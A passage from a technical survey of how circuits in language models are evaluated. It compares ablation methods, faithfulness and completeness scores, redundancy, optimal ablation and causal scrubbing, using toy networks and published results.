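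Miller and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to ask for the best circuit for a set of prompts until we say how we will test it, because "The ablation partly determines the task." They illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler produced from a written program, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x.

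One edge in this model runs from the input directly to an attention head in the second layer, which uses the edge only for the position of each token. Positions don't change when the text changes, so replacing the edge's activation with one from another input has no effect, and the circuit doesn't need the edge. Setting the activation to zero destroys the information about position, so the circuit then needs the edge. Mean ablation could give either result, because averaging separately at each position preserves this information, while a single average over all positions blends the positions together.

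Arthur Conmy and colleagues had already used this model, along with a second one, to test three automatic methods for finding circuits. The methods used activations from other inputs, or an approximation to this, but Conmy and colleagues compared the results with the edges needed under zero ablation. None of the three methods fully recovered those edges. Miller and colleagues changed the reference set to the edges needed when replacement values come from other inputs, and adapted two of the methods to score edges directly. All three methods then recovered the correct circuit perfectly. Part of their apparent failure had come from the mismatch between the ablation they were based on and the one used to define the correct edges.

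The choice is arguably less arbitrary than this suggests, because it depends on the question being asked. Replacement values that already contain part of the answer are clearly wrong for studying what the model needs to produce a behaviour from nothing. But if the question is how the model picks one name over another in a sentence that calls for a name, a reference distribution of similar sentences is clearly suitable. This is consistent with Miller and colleagues' advice that researchers should decide exactly which task they expect the circuit to perform. Their argument rules out a best circuit for a list of prompts, but there could still be one for a fully stated question.

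A second objection is that "mean ablation" doesn't specify a task until we name the data. For the IOI task, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation if it should take that decision as given. But mean ablation takes the decision as given only when the average is over sentences like those in the task. An average over general text would remove most of the signal that a name comes next, so the circuit would have to supply that signal, as it does under zero ablation.

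Even with zero ablation, the circuit may leave out that mechanism if we measure only the logit difference. If a component raises the logits of all names equally, its effect cancels when we subtract the logit of "John" from that of "Mary". We could delete the component without changing the score, unless later parts of the circuit depend on it. To require the circuit to produce a name at all, we would also need a measure such as the probability of the correct name, which falls when the model prefers some other word.

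## How is the partial model scored against the whole one?

To score a circuit, we choose a measure of performance, such as the logit difference, and average it over the test inputs. Let $m(C)$ be this average for the circuit, $m(M)$ for the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ for the empty circuit, in which we ablate every node open to ablation. Marks and colleagues define faithfulness as

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

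A circuit scores 1, the ideal, if it performs as well as the full model, and 0 if it performs no better than the empty circuit.

We subtract the empty circuit's performance because the stored averages and the parts of the model that always run can favour the right answer by themselves. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and 2 for the empty circuit. The circuit reaches 75% of the full model's logit difference, but its faithfulness is (3 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 0.5. Arora and colleagues define faithfulness the same way.

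Wang and colleagues used an earlier version of the score that had no baseline. They measured faithfulness by the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$ between the average logit differences of the full model and the circuit, so smaller is better. For their IOI circuit the gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, and they concluded that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. The 87% figure would equal the normalised score if the empty circuit had a logit difference of 0. If the empty circuit's logit difference were 1, the normalised score would be about 0.82.

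On the toy network, we can use the output $y$ on input 11 as the measure. The full network outputs 2, and the empty circuit outputs 0.75, the sum of the averages of $h_2$ and $h_3$. The circuit of $h_1$ and $h_3$ outputs 0.5, so its faithfulness is

$$\frac{0.5 - 0.75}{2 - 0.75} = -0.2.$$

The score is negative because the circuit does worse than the empty one. In the circuit, $h_3$ recomputes its value from an $h_2$ fixed at 0.5 and gets 0, instead of staying at its average of 0.25. Adding a node can therefore lower the score. For example, adding $h_3$ to the circuit with only $h_2$ lowers the score from 0.4 to 0.2. Adding $h_1$ as well raises it to 1.

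If we averaged $y$ over all four inputs of this small network, the full network and the empty circuit would both score 0.75, so the difference we divide by would be zero. On each input, the measure has to be higher the more the output favours the right answer. The logit difference does this if we always subtract the wrong verb's logit from the correct verb's.

Errors on different inputs can also cancel, because we average before dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3 on each of two sentences, and the circuit's is 6 on one and 0 on the other. Both average 3, so with a baseline of 0 the circuit's faithfulness is 1, even though it matches the model on neither sentence.

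### Ablating the circuit instead

To find out whether the model can also do the task without the circuit, Marks and colleagues ablate the circuit, run everything else, and calculate the faithfulness of the complement:

$$\text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

The ideal completeness score is 0, which means that ablating the circuit does as much damage as ablating every node. The name is confusing because a high score is a sign of an incomplete circuit.

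For the toy circuit of $h_1$ and $h_3$, only $h_2$ is left running. The output is 1.25, so the completeness score is 0.4. The scores for all eight possible circuits are as follows.

| Nodes in the circuit | Output on 11 | Faithfulness (ideal 1) | Completeness score (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| $h_1$ | 0.75 | 0 | 0.2 |
| $h_2$ | 1.25 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| $h_3$ | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
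| $h_1, h_2$ | 1.25 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| $h_1, h_3$ | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| $h_2, h_3$ | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| $h_1, h_2, h_3$ | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The circuit of $h_2$ and $h_3$ has an ideal completeness score but a faithfulness of only 0.2. Once we ablate these two nodes, $h_1$ can't affect the output, so the output falls to the baseline. But the two nodes can't reproduce the full output alone, because $h_3$ also depends on $h_1$. A circuit can therefore have a good completeness score and still leave out something the network uses.

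### Results on subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues computed both scores for circuits of many sizes on held-out agreement sentences. In Pythia-70M, about 100 nodes (learned features and error terms) accounted for most of the performance, while it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, the corresponding numbers were 500 and 50,000. In the completeness test, ablating a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the behaviour, but with neurons it took hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

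The circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted in detail were much less faithful. For subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, as in "The girl that the teacher sees", they chose circuits small enough that they could label every node by hand. The Pythia circuit had 86 nodes and the Gemma circuit had 223, and each had a faithfulness of 0.21. Their account of how the models find the subject's number and carry it past the clause is therefore based on circuits that recover about a fifth of the behaviour.

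Arora and colleagues obtained much better scores with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, again on held-out sentences. To rank a neuron, they multiplied the difference between its activations on the two sentences of a pair by an estimate of how strongly that neuron affects the logit difference.

They estimated this response in two ways. Integrated Gradients averages the slope of the logit difference at ten points between the neuron's two activations. RelP calculates the slope once, after replacing the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones. They found the hundredfold difference in size between circuits of MLP neurons and circuits of MLP outputs using Integrated Gradients. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.

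We can't combine these two numbers to conclude that a circuit of MLP outputs would need 20,000 nodes, because RelP also improved the faithfulness of such circuits. The size of a circuit at a given score depends on the ranking method as well as on the model. A large circuit may mean that the behaviour is spread over many nodes, or only that the method ranked the nodes badly.

### Fixing the score and comparing sizes

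Gao and colleagues reversed the procedure by choosing a level of performance and looking for the smallest circuit that reaches it. They measured performance by cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token. They usually set the target loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86%.

Gao and colleagues compared a weight-sparse model with a dense one that had the same training loss, on 20 simple tasks in Python code. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given target loss. The researchers measure size by the number of edges, so part of the difference may come from fewer connections per node rather than fewer nodes.

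Gao and colleagues also fitted a scale and a shift to the pruned models' final logits before measuring the loss, because these models often gave badly calibrated probabilities. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether this correction is justified in general. Suppose a circuit prefers the correct token on every input but with half the full model's logit difference. Its faithfulness would be about 0.5 (with a baseline of 0), but doubling its logits would restore the full difference and might bring it to the target loss.

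To check that the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient, they ablated each circuit and left the rest of the network intact. They report that this "cripples" the model's performance on the task, and that ablating larger circuits lowers performance slightly further. This is important evidence because rescaling can't explain it. If a circuit reached the target only with rescaled logits, and the model normally used other nodes, removing the circuit should do little damage.

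### One score for circuits of every size

If one method finds better circuits with 50 nodes and another finds better circuits with 500, the comparison between them depends on which size we pick. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, avoid this choice by scoring circuits of many sizes and combining the results. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that a method finds with a fraction $k$ of the model's edges, their two scores are

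$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the ideal value of 1, so the best possible score is 0. Mueller and colleagues estimate both areas by scoring circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joining the points with straight lines. They ablate with counterfactual activations, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those from mean ablation.

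"MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark" uses two scores, CPR and CMD, because it found that earlier work used faithfulness for two purposes. Some researchers want the components that help the model do the task, while others want every component that affects performance, including those that lower it. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.8 at every size smaller than the full model, and another method's circuits have 1.2. The CMD is 0.2 for both methods, but the CPR is 0.8 for the first and 1.2 for the second.

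A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that make the correct answer less likely. The IOI circuit includes two such components, the Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the logits of the names they attend to. When Wang and colleagues removed both from the circuit, its logit difference rose to 4.07, above the full model's 3.56. The excess would count as an improvement under CPR but as an error under CMD.

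Circuits with different kinds of nodes need a common measure of size. Mueller and colleagues count a node as all its outgoing edges, and part of a node as the same fraction of those edges. For example, if a block has 1,000 output coordinates and 50 outgoing edges, including 20 of the coordinates counts as one edge. Including a whole node therefore adds a lot to a circuit's size. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the better of two node-based methods had a CMD of 0.24, while several edge-based methods reached 0.02 or 0.03. Random circuits had a CMD of 0.75.

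The two integrals give little weight to small circuits. Circuits with less than 1% of the edges cover less than 1% of the range of $k$. If faithfulness stays between 0 and 1, two methods that differ only in these circuits can differ by at most 0.01 on either score. Yet most researchers looking for a circuit that a person can understand would care more about these circuits than about larger ones.

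The benchmark also includes a model trained to solve IOI with a known circuit, which lets Mueller and colleagues check whether a method finds the right edges. They measure the probability that a method ranks a random edge in the true circuit above a random edge outside it, so guessing should give about 0.5. Cutting each edge separately and measuring the exact effect gave only 0.28, although the same method had the best CMD on GPT-2 small. They ran this slow method on fewer examples than the others, which may partly explain the low score. They also suggest that the effects of cutting edges one at a time may poorly predict the effect of cutting many together.

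### When another part can take over

Redundancy is one reason single effects can mislead. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that contains two identical, separate circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and succeeds if either works. $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful but explains only half of what the model does.

Similarly, on the IOI task, the logit difference fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover Heads. Other heads that had contributed little before now had the largest direct effects on the output, and one of the Negative Name Mover Heads began to push the output toward the correct name.

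Wang and colleagues added to the circuit eight of the heads that took over, and called them Backup Name Mover Heads. Four already behaved much like Name Mover Heads before the ablation, while the others had different attention patterns. Wang and colleagues don't know how or why the backups take over, but suggest that dropout might be the cause. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, which favours models that still work when some parts are missing.

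The possibility of such backups led them to define a stricter completeness criterion than the single score above. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, we remove $K$ from both the circuit and the full model, and calculate the incompleteness score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

If the circuit is complete, this should always be small, so damaging the same nodes should have the same effect on the circuit as on the full model. For the model with two redundant circuits, taking $C = K = C_1$ leaves the circuit empty, but the full model still has $C_2$ and does the task as well as before.

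Both simpler scores are special cases. When $K$ is empty, the formula gives $|F(C) - F(M)|$, the faithfulness gap. When $K = C$, it gives $|F(\varnothing) - F(\overline{C})|$, because removing the circuit from itself leaves the empty circuit, and removing it from the full model leaves the complement. Dividing this by $F(M) - F(\varnothing)$ gives the absolute value of the completeness score. For the toy circuit of $h_1$ and $h_3$, the gap is $|0.75 - 1.25| = 0.5$, and dividing by 1.25 gives 0.4, as before.

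The IOI circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets and each class of heads, and the circuit and the model stayed close each time. They also searched for subsets that would make the two differ. Starting with an empty $K$, they repeatedly drew ten random heads from the rest of the circuit and added the one with the largest effect.

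This greedy search found incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, which means that the damaged circuit and the damaged model can differ by 87% of the full size of the behaviour (3.56). The circuit's faithfulness is also 87%, but this is a coincidence. One of the subsets has only four heads: an Induction Head, a Negative Name Mover Head and two that copy information from the previous token. Wang and colleagues could not work out what the circuit was missing, because such subsets mix heads from different classes.

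A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backups or the Negative Name Mover Heads, had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full 26-head circuit. By faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit is better. But with random subsets or whole classes of heads removed, the full model did much better than the 13-head circuit. The extra heads in the 26-head circuit made the explanation more complete but its faithfulness score slightly worse. Under the greedy search, however, both circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores.

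### Is every node needed?

The whole model is always a perfectly faithful and complete circuit, so researchers also need a reason to leave nodes out. Wang and colleagues call a circuit minimal if every node in it makes a difference in at least some condition. For each node $v$, there must be a set $K$ of other nodes in the circuit for which the minimality score

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

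is large. (This formula comes from a figure caption. The version in the main text leaves $K$ out of the first term and seems to be a misprint.)

When there are backups, removing $v$ alone and checking whether performance drops doesn't show whether $v$ is needed. In the model with two redundant circuits, removing one node of $C_1$ changes nothing, because $C_2$ still produces the behaviour. By this test, every node would look unnecessary. If we first remove $K = C_2$, removing a node of $C_1$ destroys the behaviour, so the node counts as needed.

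For most heads in the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues chose $K$ from the other heads of the same class. For example, after they removed two of the three Duplicate Token Heads, removing the third lowered the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60. That drop of 1.30 is 37% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. The smallest changes, for two of the backup heads, were only 0.04, or about 1%.

This is a weak requirement, because each head needs only one suitable $K$ and there are about 33 million to choose from. The absolute value also means that a head can pass by making the circuit worse. After Wang and colleagues had removed two of the Name Mover Heads, removing the third raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, and this counts as evidence that the head belongs in the circuit. (These results also start from a logit difference of 2.62 for the intact circuit, although a gap of 0.46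 implies 3.10. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.)

Mueller and colleagues avoid choosing $K$ by hand. Their area scores measure faithfulness against circuit size, so a method that includes useless edges needs a larger circuit to reach the same faithfulness and scores worse. These scores help compare methods, but they can't be used to determine whether a particular head is needed.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

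Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe redundancy using logic gates, in which several sender nodes feed into one receiver node. In an AND gate, the receiver works only if all the senders do. In an OR gate, any one sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, the receiver adds up the senders' separate contributions.

A faithful circuit needs every edge of an AND gate but only one edge of an OR gate. A good completeness score requires only one edge of an AND gate but every edge of an OR gate, because removing one sender switches off an AND gate, while an OR gate keeps working until we remove all its senders. Both tests require every edge of an ADDER gate.

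An example from Chen and colleagues has four senders. $A_1$ and $A_2$ feed an AND gate, $A_3$ and $A_4$ feed an OR gate, and the output is the sum of the two gates. Suppose each sender is 1 on the task and 0 when ablated, and we can ablate only the senders. The full model then outputs 2, and the empty circuit outputs 0.

| Senders in the circuit | Faithfulness | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
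| $A_1, A_2, A_3$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $A_1, A_3, A_4$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| $A_1, A_2, A_3, A_4$ | 1 | 0 |

The first circuit is missing half of the OR gate, which doesn't affect its faithfulness score. The second is missing half of the AND gate, which doesn't affect its completeness score. Only the circuit with all four senders scores well on both.

It doesn't follow that a circuit with two ideal scores must contain everything. Chen and colleagues assume that each receiver connects directly to the output, and the result can change when one gate feeds another. Suppose the model succeeds if $D$ works and at least one of $A$ and $B$ does:

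$$y = D \land (A \lor B).$$

The circuit of $D$ and $A$ has a faithfulness of 1 because it works without $B$, and a completeness score of 0 because $B$ can't work without $D$. But the circuit lacks $B$, which backs up $A$ in the full model. Wang and colleagues' criterion would detect this with $K = \{A\}$, since removing $A$ makes the circuit fail while $B$ keeps the full model working. The IOI heads have roughly this arrangement, with the S-Inhibition Heads as $D$, the Name Mover Heads as $A$ and the backups as $B$.

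### Why searches miss redundant parts

A circuit contains only what the search finds, and most searches start from the intact model and ablate its parts. If we ablate either sender of an OR gate alone, the output doesn't change, so each sender seems irrelevant. According to Chen and colleagues, methods that estimate each edge's effect separately find neither edge. A greedy search, which removes edges one after another, finds one of them, because removing the first makes the second necessary. Which edge it keeps depends on the order of removal, so different runs can produce different circuits.

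We can also search in the opposite direction, starting from a run on a corrupted input and restoring the original activations one at a time. Restoring a single sender is enough to switch on an OR gate, so this search finds all its edges, but it misses AND gates, which need every sender at once. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two searches, assigning edges found only by the first search to AND gates, edges found only by the second to OR gates, and edges found by both to ADDER gates. They report that in language models OR gates typically join backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often join different functions that are all necessary.

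Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the philosopher David Lewis's counterfactual account of causation, which underlies these experiments. On this account, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. When two causes are each sufficient, which philosophers call overdetermination, the effect still happens if only one is removed, so testing them separately suggests that neither matters. Mueller argues that interpretability research will systematically miss such causes.

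Mueller's second concern is that dependence isn't always transitive. In a standard example from philosophy, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would have lived if it had never moved. Similarly, a node can be essential for an intermediate step without measurably affecting the final output, so a search that scores nodes only by their effect on the output will leave it out.

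Mueller found such a gap in a circuit published by Marks and colleagues. The circuit describes how Pythia-70M continues a numbered list, and it contains a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item. No edges lead into this feature, so the circuit doesn't explain how the model computes it. Mueller repeated the search using the feature's activation as the measure instead of the logit difference. This search found features in the first layer that detect particular numbers. These fed into features for lists of numbers, and then into features for increasing sequences.

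Adding every such node would make the circuit much larger and harder to understand. Mueller recommends including at least some of them if we want to understand how the model will behave on new inputs. If we only want to know which components to edit or remove, those that directly affect the output may be enough.

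## Is the mean the right value to put in?

A circuit's score depends on the values that replace the removed activations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns that switching between zero, mean and resample ablation can change the measured effects, and so change which circuit a search recovers. Researchers also use random noise, trained constants, and activations from a matched prompt.

### What each replacement removes and adds

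Suppose a node's activation $v$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over the task data, and the output is simply $v$ plus terms that we leave alone. If we replace $v$ with $r$, the output is wrong by $r - v$. When $r$ doesn't depend on the input and has mean $\nu$ and variance $\tau^2$, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(r - v)^2] = \sigma^2 + \tau^2 + (\nu - \mu)^2.$$

The $\sigma^2$ term comes from losing the information in $v$, so no replacement of this sort can avoid it. The replacement adds one of the other two terms if it varies from run to run, and the other if its average is wrong.

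| Replacement | What it removes | What it adds | Squared error here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything that varies, and the usual level | A level that may be far from normal | $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$ |
| Mean | Everything that varies over the reference data | A value that may never occur | $\sigma^2$ |
| Resample | The link between the node and the current input | Information about another input | $2\sigma^2$ |
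| Counterfactual | Whatever differs between the two prompts | The other prompt's version of it | Depends on the pairs |
| Gaussian noise | Detail that is small compared with the noise | Random variation with variance $\tau^2$ | $\tau^2$ |
| Optimal constant | Everything that varies over the task data | As little error as a constant can | $\sigma^2$ |

In the toy network, $h_2$ has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. If we cut only its edge to $y$, the squared error is 0.25 with the mean and 0.5 with resampling. Resampling adds the variance a second time, because the value we insert varies as much as the one we removed.

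In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson call an ablation total if the replacement doesn't depend on the input, and partial otherwise. Gaussian noise is partial because we add it to the original activation, so the result still depends on the input. Its error is $\tau^2$ regardless of how much information $v$ contains about the input, so it measures how sensitive the output is to $v$. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a proposal for testing explanations of neural networks, adds that noise may have no effect when the activations are much larger than the noise.

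Counterfactual ablation is partial too, because the replacement value keeps whatever the original and matched sentences share. It also pushes the rest of the model towards the wrong verb. Suppose $v$ is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, in equal numbers. Replacing $v$ with its mean, 0, gives a squared error of 1. A resampled value has the right sign half the time and is off by 2 otherwise, so its average squared error is 2. The value from the matched sentence always has the wrong sign, so its squared error is 4. Li and Janson point out that counterfactual ablation relies on prompts that share nearly all their tokens, and that suitable pairs may be impossible to construct for more general behaviours.

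By this definition, even Wang and colleagues' averages are slightly partial, because they depend on the template of the input.

### When mean ablation and resampling agree

Although resampling doubled the squared error in the example, it gave the same average output as the mean. This is true of any linear network, as noted earlier. To see why, we can fix the input and write $f(a)$ for the partial model's output when the complement's activations are $a$. If $f$ is linear, so that $f(a) = w \cdot a + b$, then

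$$\mathbb{E}[f(a)] = w \cdot \mathbb{E}[a] + b = f(\mu).$$

One run with the mean then gives the same output as the average of many resampled runs, so a score based on the average logit difference would be the same for both. The squared error still differs, because it measures how far each run's output is from the right one.

If $f$ is curved, we can write $a = \mu + \delta$ and approximate $f$ near the mean by

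$$f(\mu + \delta) \approx f(\mu) + \nabla f(\mu) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ at $\mu$. When we average over resampled activations, the middle term vanishes because $\delta$ averages to zero. The last term becomes a sum of products $H_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_i \delta_j]$, and the $\mathbb{E}[\delta_i \delta_j]$ are the entries of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. So

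$$\mathbb{E}[f(a)] - f(\mu) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tr}(H\Sigma).$$

If a single node is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the output is $f(a) = a^2$, the second derivative is 2 and the variance is 0.25, so the formula gives a difference of 0.25. This is exact, because the output averages 0.5 over resampled runs and is $0.5^2 = 0.25$ when the node is set to its mean.

The off-diagonal terms matter when the model multiplies two activations, as it does in attention (a weight times a vector) and in gated MLP blocks. If $f(a) = a_1 a_2$, the formula gives the covariance of $a_1$ and $a_2$. When two nodes tend to be active together, their average product is larger than the product of their means. If we draw the two values from separate inputs, the covariance is zero and the difference disappears.

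The approximation fails for the toy network. With $x_1 = 1$, its output is

$$y = \text{ReLU}(2h_2 - 1) + h_2,$$

and the ReLU has a kink exactly at $h_2 = 0.5$, where it has no second derivative. The actual difference is 0.5, since we found earlier that the output is 0.5 with the mean and averages 1 with resampling. Even with smooth functions, we should expect the formula to work only when the activations vary little compared with the distance over which $f$ bends. An experiment that replaces nearly all of a model's neurons at once probably doesn't meet that condition.

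### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson approach the problem by asking how well the model could have performed without the component. They answer with the constant that keeps the ablated model's output as close as possible to the original:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\, L\big(M(x;\ do(v = a)),\ M(x)\big).$$

In the circuit experiments, $L$ is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The loss of the ablated model measures how important the component is.

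They first distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts later activations into a state that training never prepared the model for. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the component contributed.

No total ablation can have a lower average loss than the optimal constant. If $g(a)$ is the average loss with the constant $a$, then inserting random values $R$ that don't depend on the input gives an average loss of $\mathbb{E}[g(R)]$. An average can't be lower than the minimum, so

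$$g(a^*) \le \mathbb{E}[g(R)].$$

Zero, mean and resample ablation each remove all the information the component carried about the current input. Li and Janson conclude that if any of them gives a higher loss than $a^*$, the whole difference is due to spoofing.

In the toy network, we can find $a^*$ by hand if we use squared error as the loss. When we replace $h_2$ and compare the outputs with 0, 1, 0 and 2, the average error is 1.25 for zero ablation, 1.25 for resampling and 0.75 for the mean. The minimum is 0.6375, at $h_2 = 0.65$. The best guess from $x_1$ alone is 0.5 when $x_1$ is 0 and 1 when $x_1$ is 1, which gives an error of 0.625. The lost information therefore accounts for 0.625 of the error. The optimal constant adds only 0.0125 to that, while resampling doubles it. The optimal constant also changes the circuit's behaviour. With $h_2$ at 0.5, the circuit of $h_1$ and $h_3$ gives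 the same output for every input, but with $h_2$ at 0.65 it outputs 0.65 when $x_1$ is 0 and 0.95 when $x_1$ is 1.

When the downstream computation is linear and the loss is squared error, $a^*$ is the mean. Li and Janson show that this extends to vectors if the slopes and the rest of the output are independent of the component. They warn that the mean can be an arbitrarily poor choice in a nonlinear model. Because no formula gives $a^*$ directly, they start at the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

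### How much does the optimal constant change?

Li and Janson ablated each head and MLP block of GPT-2 small separately on the IOI task and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions.

| Replacement | Average loss over components | Loss of the optimal constant as a share of this method's loss (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
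| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% |

If we accept their argument, two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation comes from the value we inserted, for the median component. With resampling, the share is over 80%. Counterfactual ablation comes close to the optimal constant for the median component, so a minority of components must cause the large difference between the two averages.

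They then searched for whole circuits, training the constants together with the choice of edges. At 1,000 edges, the best IOI circuit had 32% lower loss with optimal constants than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with the mean and 88% lower than with resampling. The comparison put optimal ablation at a disadvantage, because it used a single constant per node for all token positions while the other methods had a separate value for each position.

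The choice of replacement also changed how good the hand-built IOI circuit looked. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss than the hand-built one. With the other three methods, automatic searches found circuits with fewer edges and 84–85% lower loss. Li and Janson argue that the careful manual work probably found the important components, and that spoofing made the result look bad. But trained constants might also compensate for what a circuit lacks, making the losses of good and bad circuits more similar. These results don't show which explanation is right.

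Li and Janson acknowledge a related danger, that the constants may bring out mechanisms the model didn't previously use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because a model with many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found give some reason to doubt this, because they are spare mechanisms for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. A constant trained on IOI sentences can also encode whatever those sentences have in common, as an average over them can.

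In another experiment, Li and Janson compared trained constants with Gaussian noise in GPT-2-XL, on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". They used each to corrupt the tokens that name the subject, then restored the original outputs of a few layers and measured how much of the lost probability of "Paris" came back. With noise, restoring five consecutive attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2%. With constants, the maximum was 42.6%, for layers 30 to 34. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the averages were 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with constants, so recovery was more concentrated in a few layers with constants. They trained each constant to make the restoration succeed, which partly explains the higher maximum but can't explain the lower averages in the middle layers, because the same training would have raised those too.

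Mueller and colleagues later included optimal ablation in their benchmark. They again started from the mean over the task data, but trained the constant for each component separately and in advance. This takes less compute than training the constants along with the circuit. However, the best constant for a component when everything else runs normally may not be the best when most of the model is ablated, for the same reason that the effects of single ablations don't add up.

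### Activations that the model never produces

As we saw, probably no input sets many nodes to their means at once. The circle described earlier is the extreme case, because every activation has length 1 and their mean has length 0. A milder version of the same thing happens with any activation that varies. If $v$ is a vector with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|v\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \text{tr}(\Sigma),$$

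so the mean vector is shorter than a typical activation, and the difference grows with the variance.

A change in the residual stream's size affects the score because layer normalisation divides the stream by a measure of its size. If ablation reduces that size from 10 to 4, each remaining contribution becomes 2.5 times as large after normalisation. A circuit that contributes only a little towards the right answer could then appear to account for most of the logit difference.

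Jacob Drori (2026) measured this in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, while repeating Gao and colleagues' experiments on small models trained on simple stories. The residual stream after the last layer was smaller in the pruned models than in the originals. Drori then ran the original model on each batch, stored the factors its normalisation steps divided by, and reused them in the pruned model. With these factors fixed, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

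Drori's circuits used zero ablation, which shortens the stream even more than mean ablation does because it also removes $\mu$. For mean ablation, the shortening follows from the formula above unless the circuit's outputs largely cancel those of the complement, but these experiments don't measure how large the effect is. Holding the normalisation factors fixed would be an easy check to add to any mean-ablation test.

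Arora and colleagues also object that zero ablation produces off-distribution activations, although zero may be the more natural value in sparse models. Drori found that zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same loss. One possible reason is that Gao and colleagues' design sets three-quarters of the activations at each node location to zero on any input, so zero is the most common value there and many nodes rarely take their mean value. Drori later wondered whether mean ablation would have given more faithful circuits, though those circuits would have needed around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing between "he" and "she".

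Resampling doesn't avoid the problem either. Replacement values taken from a single input do occur together, but not with the circuit's activations on the current input. Li and Janson note that we can usually work out a neuron's activation almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any intervention on part of a model creates an impossible combination. They care more about whether the combination misleads the rest of the model than about whether it is impossible, and by their measurements resampling misleads it more than the mean does.

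### Causal scrubbing

When we leave a node out of a circuit, we usually mean that the model may rely on the node's activation staying in its normal range, but that its value on this particular input contains nothing relevant to the task. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, prefers resampling because it closely matches this claim. Over many draws, the node keeps its usual distribution of values and loses only its connection to the current input. The stronger claim that the model makes no use of the activation at all would fail for almost any model, because replacing the activation with an enormous number would break the model.

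Causal scrubbing extends the idea to nodes inside the circuit. A hypothesis must supply a simpler graph that explains the behaviour, and match each of its nodes to a node of the model. We can then make two kinds of replacement:

- If a node supposedly represents some fact about the input, we replace its activation with one from another input for which that fact is the same.
- If a node is supposedly irrelevant, we replace its activation with one from a random input.

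The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis is right, average performance should hardly change.

For example, we claimed earlier that $h_3$ in the toy network represents whether both inputs are 1. Under this claim, we may replace $h_3$ on input 10 with its value on 00, 01 or 10. That value is always 0, so the output stays the same. If we claimed instead that $h_3$ represents $x_1$, we could use its value on 11, which would raise the output on input 10 from 0 to 1 and count against the claim. Mean ablation could not distinguish the two hypotheses. Even causal scrubbing doesn't catch every mistake, as Redwood Research acknowledges, because it tests only whether the hypothesis groups inputs correctly.

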